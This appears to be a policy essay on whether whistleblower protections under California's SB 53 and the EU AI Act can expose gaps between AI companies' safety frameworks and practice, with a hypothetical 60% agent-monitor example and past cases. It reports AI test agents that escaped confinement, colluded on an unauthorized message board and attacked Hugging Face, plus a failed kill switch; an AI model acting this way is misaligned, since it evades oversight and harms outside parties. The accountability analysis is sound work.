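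These scores do not directly measure how much an employee can report. A company loses points for omitting a practice or for committing to it in vague words like "may consider", but either one leaves staff with less to report. The criteria are also deliberately demanding. The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, and they acknowledge that other evaluators could reasonably score some passages differently. SaferAI had also helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42.

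In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, from September 2025, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". If testers found a serious new weakness and nobody updated the safety case, an employee could report a broken commitment under the older wording. Under the newer wording, she would also need to know that someone had deemed an update necessary.

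The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". An employee can tell whether a named council reviewed a decision, but she would have much more trouble showing that whichever body reviewed it was not the appropriate one.

xAI made similar changes between February and August 2025. In the earlier version it committed to external red-team testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. By August, the testing commitment had gone and the company wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement. If an xAI employee saw managers decide not to call the police, the August wording would give her no broken promise to report.

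Some commitments are much easier to check, such as Microsoft's promise to re-evaluate its models at least every six months. If Microsoft is a large frontier developer and its current framework still includes that promise, almost anyone on the project could notice a missed date and report it.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting that the company had not followed the policy. If a company puts such a promise in the framework it files under SB 53, punishing a whistleblower could arguably violate the framework. The Attorney General could then seek the penalty for violating a framework, which is far larger than the one for retaliation. Anthropic has since replaced that policy and has a separate framework for compliance with state laws, so the promise may not carry over.

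All the quoted versions date from before SB 53 took effect, and companies may have tightened their language or loosened it further since.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) gives a harsher assessment, but only of OpenAI's April 2025 framework. It distinguishes what the framework demands from what it requests, encourages or allows. It concludes that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, does not demand even that, and allows its chief executive to deploy dangerous capabilities, especially if other companies do so. If this is right, OpenAI's staff would have had almost no broken commitments to report under that version.

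Vague language can also have an innocent explanation. Stelling and colleagues note that companies may need flexibility while nobody knows which safety practices will work, and that rigid commitments could distort how they assess risk. They conclude that current frameworks suit internal experimentation better than external accountability. But California now uses these documents for accountability, and an employee who relies on one for protection needs it to contain definite commitments.

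Even an auditor with full access can struggle to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers might have to declare that they cannot determine compliance, or might just tick boxes for commitments "so vague they cover a wide range of company behaviors". They suggest replacing optional clauses with commitments that apply under stated conditions. For example, a company that says it "may" consult outside experts could instead specify which test results would require it to do so. Employees who saw those results would then know whether the company had broken its commitment.

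### Can an employee report a breach of an ambiguous promise?

Wording can be general without being ambiguous. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI treated the model this way without definitive evidence that it had reached the High threshold.

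The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had nonetheless left out safeguards that its framework required for such models. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

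OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites page 29 of the system card, where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

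If an OpenAI engineer had read the framework as the Midas Project did and reported the missing safeguards to the Attorney General, the law would probably have protected her, even if OpenAI's reading was correct. She needed only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, and a lawyer outside the company had read the same documents the same way.

Employees can therefore still be protected when a promise is ambiguous, if the company broke it on at least one reasonable reading. Protection is much less likely when the promise is general. If the framework had required only "safeguards appropriate to the model's risk", it would have been hard to find a reasonable reading on which OpenAI had clearly broken it.

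Outsiders made the allegation after comparing public documents, so nobody needed a whistleblower to notice the possible gap. But an insider involved in the release might know how the model did on the substitute tests for autonomy, or whether OpenAI settled on its interpretation before or after it discovered that the safeguards were missing.

### A constructed example: the 60% monitor

In a hypothetical example, a large frontier developer in California uses AI agents to write and run its software. A monitoring system checks what the agents do and alerts staff to anything suspicious, but it covers only 60% of internal runs because nobody has connected it to a new group of servers. An engineer who maintains the logs and a safety researcher both notice the gap, but only the researcher is a covered employee.

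Whether they can safely report it depends largely on one sentence in the company's framework:

| Wording in the framework | Does 60% coverage break it? | Is the engineer protected? | Is the researcher protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We monitor every internal agent run." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We monitor at least half of internal agent runs." | No | No | Only for a catastrophic danger |
| "We monitor our agents' actions." | Arguably | Probably | Probably |
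| "We monitor our agents' actions where appropriate." | Probably not | Probably not | Only for a catastrophic danger |
| No mention of monitoring | Probably not | Probably not | Only for a catastrophic danger |

The monitor and the risk are the same in every row. Neither employee could report a broken promise under "at least half", but outsiders would at least learn from this wording that the company may be leaving many runs unmonitored. They learn almost nothing from "where appropriate", which could also describe 5% coverage.

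The plain sentence "We monitor our agents' actions" is the difficult one. The company could argue that it never promised to monitor every action. The engineer could reply that an ordinary reader would not expect two in five runs to go unmonitored. His case would be stronger if the company had also written that the risk of sabotage was low because of its monitoring, and weaker if the company monitored 99% of runs.

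If the framework does not mention monitoring at all, the employee could try to argue that it falls short of SB 53, which requires the company to describe how it manages the risk that a model will get round oversight during internal use. But the company could describe other precautions, such as limits on what its agents can access, without mentioning a monitor.

Suppose the framework contains the first sentence and managers honestly believed it. The engineer emails his manager that coverage is only 60%. The company may have a good-faith defense for what it has already published, but not for failing to follow its framework. If the managers read his email and then repeat the claim in the next transparency report, they will find it much harder to argue good faith. If the company later dismisses him, the email is also evidence that he made a report.

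Under the looser wording, the researcher has to show reasonable cause to believe that the unmonitored runs pose a specific danger of catastrophe. She might be able to if the new servers run agents with strong hacking abilities. She could cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents can escape and harm another company, but she would also need reason to believe that an incident could reach SB 53's threshold for casualties or damage. If the new servers only run agents that tidy up documentation, she probably couldn't make a protected report.

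If both worked in Dublin, their job titles would not matter, and the wording would matter less. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that 60% coverage fell short of the company's duty to mitigate systemic risk. If the company had told the AI Office that it monitored every run, they could also report that claim as an attempt to hide the breach. They might have no protection if the agents ran on a model that the company had never released.

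### What does silence tell an outsider?

How much should the statement "We monitor every internal agent run" reassure someone outside the company who has never heard an employee contradict it?

Which gaps employees can report depends first on how many people would know of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows of a gap has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is then 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is about 23% for five people and 92% for 50.

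Now suppose the outsider starts out believing there is a 30% chance of a gap. Assume also that nobody reports a gap that does not exist, and that the outsider would hear about any report. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a gap given silence is:

(0.30 × 0.95^*n*) / (0.30 × 0.95^*n* + 0.70)

With five people, the outsider's belief falls only from 30% to about 25%, but with 50 people it falls to about 3%. Silence seems to be good evidence when many people would have known.

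The weak point is the assumption that employees decide independently whether to report. Employees at one company have the same managers, often own shares in it and hear about the same dismissals. Homewood and colleagues list reasons why staff might withhold information from a reviewer, including fear of retaliation, high pay and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. They also cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared the reward, and suggest that a rise in an AI company's value could be such a reward. These pressures affect many employees at once, and each of the 50 may also assume that another has already reported the problem.

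Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the company has frightened everyone into silence, and a 50% chance that it hasn't, in which case each person has a 10% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 5%.

| People who know | Chance that someone reports, if independent | Belief in a gap after silence, if independent | Chance that someone reports, with shared fear | Belief in a gap after silence, with shared fear |
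|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 3% | 50% | 18% |

If a shared fear could be keeping all 50 people quiet, their silence lowers the outsider's belief only to about 18%. The silence of 500 people would lower it no further, because the same fear could be keeping all of them quiet.

The outsider may also never hear about a report, because covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. In the earlier example of 50 independent employees, if the public learns of a reported gap only one time in five, public silence lowers the outsider's belief from 30% to about 26%. KQED similarly points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed that their models broke out of containment, which does not mean it has never happened at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

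Vague wording makes the absence of reports even less informative. If the framework's wording is "every internal agent run", all 50 people who know about the 60% monitor have a violation they can safely report. If the wording is "where appropriate", perhaps only the five covered employees among them are protected, and only if they can show a catastrophic danger. If the other 45 keep quiet for that reason, the chance of a report falls from 92% to at most 23%.

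## Have insiders exposed such gaps before?

Insiders have exposed several gaps between what AI companies said about safety and what they did. Nearly all the known cases concern OpenAI, and most became public through journalists, whom SB 53 does not list as protected recipients. The main cases illustrate what kinds of gap insiders notice and how much they can prove, but they predate the law and so can't show how well it works.

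### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It pledged to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run models.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, days after the team's two leaders resigned, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team had never received anything close to that share. About six anonymous people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI set the team's compute budget every quarter, that the budget was far below the pledge, and that executives routinely refused requests for extra capacity. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team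 had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

These accounts are good evidence that the team got little, although The New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise by then because, according to one of Kahn's sources, the company never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, a team with 1% or 2% was on track. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which made the promise difficult to keep on any reading, unless other safety work counted toward it.

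If SB 53 had been in force, an employee would have had trouble reporting this as a violation. OpenAI made the pledge in an announcement, and SB 53 requires a company to keep only the commitments in its framework. The employee would have had to argue that the announcement was a misleading statement about how OpenAI managed catastrophic risk. If the framework had contained the same pledge with a figure for each year, anyone who saw the compute budget could have checked whether OpenAI was keeping it.

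### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. Its then-new Preparedness Framework described how it would evaluate them for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply the framework.

Three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post, in a report the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one said. They also said OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the model before testing began.

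OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said the tests took a single week, which was enough time to complete them. He said the team had practised beforehand and had evaluators in several cities ready to start. If a test had turned up anything alarming, he said, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version that the team had already tested. But he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team had agreed not to do it that way again.

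Fortune (2024) later reported that staff had nine days rather than a week. The two figures may measure different things, such as the tests and the whole period before launch. Both sides agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether the testing was good enough. An outsider can't settle that from the number of days.

Neither report suggests that OpenAI had promised a minimum testing period. A similar rush today might not violate SB 53 if the team completed every test the framework required, even if the testers thought the results were unreliable. A covered employee could report the danger, but only if she had grounds to believe it was catastrophic. According to the Washington Post report, many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so their complaint was mostly about the process.

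### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before anyone outside the companies used them. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that the companies had already used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He had risked equity worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's departure agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

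Microsoft first denied the account and then reversed itself, as Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, noted in an August 2024 letter to Sam Altman. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places Microsoft's confirmation after The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which must be wrong if the letter already mentioned it. The article adds, citing that investigation, that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not brought it up.

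This is the best-confirmed of the AI disclosures, because the company withdrew its denial. It probably helped that Kokotajlo's allegation was specific. He said that users in India had received answers from GPT-4 before the board approved it, and Microsoft could check whether they had.

Microsoft's 2023 statement may still have been literally true. If the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India but before the general release, the companies had "exercised this review process". But a reader would have assumed that the review came before the test.

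### A break-in and a complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The newspaper's anonymous sources said that executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. OpenAI acknowledged the incident and said it had dealt with it.

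SB 53 would not have changed this. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and nobody was hurt, so the break-in would not count as a critical safety incident.

The same month, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays some whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure paperwork.

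The SEC does not normally say what it has done with a complaint, so it isn't known whether it found the allegations justified. The complaint was about whether staff could report on a safety method, not about the method itself. It could succeed only if the agreements broke an existing law.

### Resignations and general warnings

David Robinson was probably the person best placed to know about gaps in OpenAI's public safety documents. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On 3 October 2026, days after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

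Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson's essay, in which he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take the care he believes is necessary. He objected to its practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, his examples included the July attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the company's pace made this next to impossible. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

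The published quotations contain no accusation that OpenAI put something false in a safety report. This doesn't show that the reports were accurate, because Robinson may have felt bound by confidentiality or thought a wrong sentence in a system card mattered less than the culture that produced it. His criticism is also compatible with every report being true, since a company can describe its tests accurately and still do too few of them.

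Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a month earlier was similar. He had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a social media post, he accused AI companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Such warnings may influence public opinion, but an Attorney General can't compare them with a filing.

### Which routes did insiders use?

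| Disclosure | Route | How far confirmed | Would California law protect this route today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% compute pledge | Anonymous sources to the press | Several sources agree; OpenAI did not respond | No |
| GPT-4o testing | Anonymous sources to the press | OpenAI's side confirmed the single week but denied cutting corners | No |
| Bing test in India | Former employee to the press | Microsoft confirmed it after denying it | No |
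| 2023 break-in at OpenAI | Anonymous sources to the press | OpenAI acknowledged it | No |
| OpenAI's agreements | Complaint to the SEC, later in the press | No public finding | Yes, for an employee who reports a violation |
| Robinson's criticisms | Essay in the press | General criticism; OpenAI defended its approach | No |
| Coxon's warning | Social media | General criticism | No |

Five of the seven disclosures in the table went through the press and one through social media. Only the SEC complaint went to an authority first. This is partly because a report that an agency keeps confidential would not appear in the table.

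Employees also had good reasons to go to a journalist. In 2023 and 2024, safety promises were usually voluntary, so an employee who saw the company break one had no obvious authority to tell. A reporter does not need a legal violation to write a story and can combine partial accounts from several people, as Kahn did. But readers have to trust sources they cannot identify, and the company can decline to answer.

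SB 53 now gives employees an authority they can report to, at least when the promise is in a framework. But the Act would protect almost none of the same people if they came forward today in the same way.

### The attack that insiders did not expose

The best-documented safety failure at an AI company became public without an insider exposing it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced this the same week and said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released.

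METR examined the agents' logs and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, whereas early accounts had suggested that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

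If OpenAI's dates are right, the company did not know for about a week that its agents were responsible for the attack. An employee can't report an attack that nobody at the company has noticed. This seriously limits what whistleblowing can do about AI, because some of the most important gaps are failures of monitoring, which leave employees uninformed too.

Some employees may have foreseen the danger. According to The New York Times, two had warned executives about poor monitoring. Turner, Scorah and Koch write that OpenAI had also caught the agents breaking their confinement to collude, and still did not monitor the agents' reasoning. Neither warning sign is known to have reached an authority before the attack.

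OpenAI's critics also accuse it of disclosing the attack only after the victim had. It did, but that is weak evidence of concealment if OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. The critics' complaint about later incidents is stronger. OpenAI's agents had also interfered with a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Turner, Scorah and Koch say the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Some employees presumably knew during those weeks, but none is known to have spoken up.

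### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

KQED concluded that it did not, and that seems clearly right for three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody is known to have taken OpenAI's model weights or to have been hurt, and the known damage is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its own developer, could plausibly apply.

METR's findings make the fourth category more plausible than it looked in July. Agents that secretly pass messages on an unauthorized board are getting around a control OpenAI put in place. But the Act requires deception, and using a forbidden channel is not quite the same as deceiving anyone. It would matter whether the agents tried to hide the board or gave false accounts of what they were doing. Their behavior would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is easier to argue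 when 700 agents attack a company together than when one does.

If the attack qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery, or until 4 August, to report it to OES. A public announcement would not have been enough. There is no public record of such a report. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, which may or may not include OES. The Act also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders have no good way to find out.

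A different violation might have been easier for an employee to report. In late July, outside experts said the models in the attack might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026). If they had, and the policy was part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company broke a commitment if it continued development, whether or not the attack was a reportable incident. OpenAI's staff could look at the results of its capability tests, while the outside experts had to infer the models' abilities from what the agents had done.

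Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and reported it to a government body. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her, since she would have been warning about a danger rather than a violation. In California, she would have needed to be a covered employee with grounds to expect a catastrophe. An accurate prediction of what happened, a break-in at another company with no reported injuries, would not have met that threshold.

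### Who exposes fraud in other industries?

The AI record is too short to say how often insiders catch false statements. Researchers on corporate fraud have much more to work with.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found most of the cases through shareholder lawsuits, and removed those that courts had dismissed or that ended in very small settlements. They then searched news reports and other records to find out who first exposed each fraud.

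Among frauds that the companies' own management did not reveal, no single group exposed a majority. Employees exposed about 17%, journalists and industry regulators (such as the agencies that oversee drugs or energy) about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC about 7%. Employees therefore exposed more frauds than either auditors or the SEC, the two groups whose job was to examine companies' accounts.

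Employees exposed 41% of fraud cases in health care, against 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute this difference largely to money. Under the False Claims Act, someone who shows that a company has defrauded the US government can receive part of what the government recovers, and the government buys a lot of health care. But of the whistleblowers whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed.

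In the 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, analyzed 1,921 fraud cases that its members had investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and 52% of the tips came from employees. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that employee tips uncovered about 22% of the cases, not far from the figure of Dyck and colleagues.

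Most of those cases involved people stealing from or cheating their own employers. A company wants to know if an employee is inflating invoices, but it has much less reason to welcome a report that its own safety framework is inaccurate. The study by Dyck and colleagues is a better comparison for AI because the companies in it were deceiving outsiders.

Whistleblowing could also help if companies become more honest after an accusation. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) examined companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the US Department of Labor under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Compared with similar companies, they became less likely to misreport their finances, and the difference lasted at least two years.

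The study can't completely rule out other explanations. Employees may be most likely to complain when a company's conduct is unusually bad, and that conduct might have improved anyway. But if the effect is real, a report can be useful even when nobody outside learns its contents. Nobody could run the same study on AI companies yet, because there is no agreed list of their misstatements.

### Ranbaxy and the dates of the tests

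In 2004, the head of research at Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, asked one of his directors, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how much of the data the company had given regulators was unreliable. As the journalist Katherine Eban recounts in *Dirty Medicine* (2013), Thakur's team compared the company's submissions with the underlying records it could find and discovered that Ranbaxy had invented data for drugs it sold around the world. The head of research presented the findings to members of the board. He resigned when the company did not correct the problem, and Thakur left in 2005.

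That August, Thakur began writing to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a false name. The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factories the following year and blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs in 2008. In May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first message, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA. The company paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur, who had also sued under the False Claims Act, received more than $48 million.

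One practice that Ranbaxy admitted shows why the whistleblower could prove his case. Drug makers must test stored samples at set intervals, for example after three, six and nine months, to check whether a medicine stays effective. Ranbaxy reported following such a schedule for some batches, but it had run some of the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. An inspector can find the mismatch just by comparing the dates in the report with those in the laboratory's records.

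### Theranos and the discarded results

Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung joined its laboratory in 2013, soon after university. She noticed that its machines often failed quality control checks, in which staff test a sample whose correct result they already know. She later testified that staff discarded some readings as outliers until the rest were good enough to pass.

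Cheung raised this with her managers and resigned after about six months. A colleague, Tyler Shultz, had written anonymously to New York State's health department about another practice. Laboratories must regularly test samples from an outside body, using the same methods they use for patients, and report the results. Shultz alleged that Theranos reported results for these samples from conventional machines, even though it used its own devices for some patients' tests.

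Both later spoke to John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal. In June 2015, a lawyer for Theranos sent Cheung a letter accusing her of disclosing trade secrets and threatening to sue. In September, she wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors arrived within days, and in January 2016 the agency announced that problems at the laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. Theranos withdrew two years of results from its devices, and the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate. In 2022, a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, though for deceiving investors rather than regulators.

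Theranos was secretive, and Cheung had worked there for only six months in a junior job. She could still show the agency what was wrong because she had worked with the machines and knew what a laboratory should do when a control sample fails.

### How much carries over to AI?

Thakur and Cheung each had a record that contradicted what the company had reported, and an accepted standard for how to do the work, such as running a nine-month test after nine months. An AI employee may lack these.

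AI employees often have better records to draw on than this comparison suggests, because AI companies keep extensive logs of what their systems do. If a developer claims to monitor every internal run, its logs can show that it monitors only 60% of them. A skipped test also leaves an obvious gap in the files, much as it did at Ranbaxy.

It is harder to show that a test was inadequate. Suppose a company did test its model for biological weapons risk, but a researcher believes the testers did not try hard enough to get dangerous answers out of it. Even with every log from the test, she could not point to an accepted rule for how long testers should try, what tools they should give the model or how many failed attempts are enough to call it safe. Her manager could reply, perhaps sincerely, that the effort was reasonable. The dispute over GPT-4o was similar, since people who knew the schedule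 disagreed about whether one week was enough.

The companies' own documents can partly make up for this. If a company promises in its framework that testers will spend at least 100 hours on each dangerous capability, staff can hold it to that number, even if experts would have chosen a different one. Such a commitment is probably the closest thing an AI employee has to Ranbaxy's testing schedule.

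Thakur and Cheung had both left their companies by the time they wrote to the federal agencies, so a ban on dismissing them would no longer have helped. Cheung had more reason to fear a lawsuit. SB 53's ban on contracts that block protected reports would help someone in her position who had been a covered employee at a frontier developer and went to the Attorney General, but it would not cover conversations like hers with Carreyrou.

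Both had also seen internal complaints fail and found agencies that could send inspectors to examine the evidence. Without inspectors, Cheung's letter would have been one former employee's word against that of a company then valued at about $9 billion.

### The gaps that nobody exposed

These cases make whistleblowing look more effective than it is because they include only gaps that somebody exposed. Nobody knows how many laboratories had a worried employee who kept quiet.

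The 17% figure has the same problem, because it is a share of the frauds that came to light, not of all frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate how many stay hidden. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, which forced all its clients to find new auditors. The new auditors, and everyone else who dealt with these companies, had good reason to examine them carefully.

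Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. They divided the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients, which had come under closer scrutiny. This method assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups and that the scrutiny exposed almost every fraud among the former clients. If some of those frauds also stayed hidden, the true share is lower.

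If employees expose 17% of the frauds that come to light, and only a third come to light, then employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds. This estimate is crude, partly because the two studies do not count exactly the same things, but it suggests that even in an industry with accounting rules, auditors and regulators, whistleblowers do not stop most frauds.

In the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators and journalists examined OpenAI much more closely and found several more incidents within weeks. The episode loosely resembles the Andersen collapse, though it is a less clear-cut case. OpenAI may have had more incidents than its competitors, or it may only have been examined more closely. Most known disclosures concern OpenAI, but until someone examines the other developers as closely, this is poor evidence that they have less to disclose.

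## What do authorities do with a report, and what becomes public?

After Thakur and Cheung wrote to federal agencies, inspectors went to look at the evidence, but California's SB 53 provides no inspectors. What happens to a report there depends largely on whether the Attorney General decides to investigate and what he can get the company to hand over. The EU's AI Office has had stronger powers only since 2 August 2026.

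### What happens to a report in California?

The Attorney General refers calls to the whistleblower hotline to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, according to LawAI, so a report may end up with another agency. If an employee says her company has broken its frontier AI framework, the appropriate authority is fairly clearly the Attorney General, since only he can sue for SB 53's penalties.

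The Attorney General does not have to investigate a report or sue. SB 53 sets no deadline for him to respond and does not require him to tell the employee what he has done. The company must give monthly updates on reports made through its internal channel, so the employee could hear more from the company than she does from the state.

If he does investigate, general state law lets him subpoena documents and answers before he files a lawsuit. If the company objects that he is asking for too much, he has to persuade a court to enforce the subpoena.

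LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks either. Suppose a safety researcher tells him that her company is about to release a model that could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that the company has kept every promise in its vaguely worded framework. SB 53 protects her job and lets him pass her report to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing any risk to trade secrets and security. But it gives him no obvious way to stop the release.

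OES has even less power. It must review developers' incident reports, may review those from the public, and can pass both on to the same officials. It cannot fine companies under the Act, and LawAI finds that it lacks clear power to make them change their behavior. If a company sends a three-sentence report that a model deceived its staff, OES can ask for more detail, but the company could decline.

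Someone at OES also has to understand those three sentences well enough to know what to ask. LawAI recommends that both OES and the Attorney General have access to specialist expertise and work closely together.

### What can the EU's AI Office do?

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A national authority that receives a report about one of these companies therefore has to involve the AI Office to get those duties enforced.

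The AI Office can begin by requesting documents and information, and must say what it wants, why, and by when. If the answers do not show whether the company complies with the Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its advisory panel of independent scientists. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model through the company's API or other technical means, including access to source code.

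It can then require the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information or for refusing access to a model, which gives companies a reason to answer accurately and in full the first time.

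Document requests will probably reveal more about disclosure gaps than model evaluations do. Testing a model can show the AI Office what the model can do, but not what share of the company's internal runs is monitored. In the earlier example of the monitor that covers 60% of runs, the AI Office would need the company's coverage figures, and an employee could tell the office that those figures exist.

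These powers have the same limits as the Act. They may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### What does California accuse OpenAI of?

The California Attorney General's first major case about AI agents shows how little an authority may learn without help from inside a company. Rob Bonta opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he announced the investigation in August, a month earlier than some news reports suggest, and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. He sued the company on 16 November.

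The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests its models. According to the state, OpenAI claimed to run experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes (isolated test environments). The state alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards might not contain the models but continued testing anyway, and that it "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

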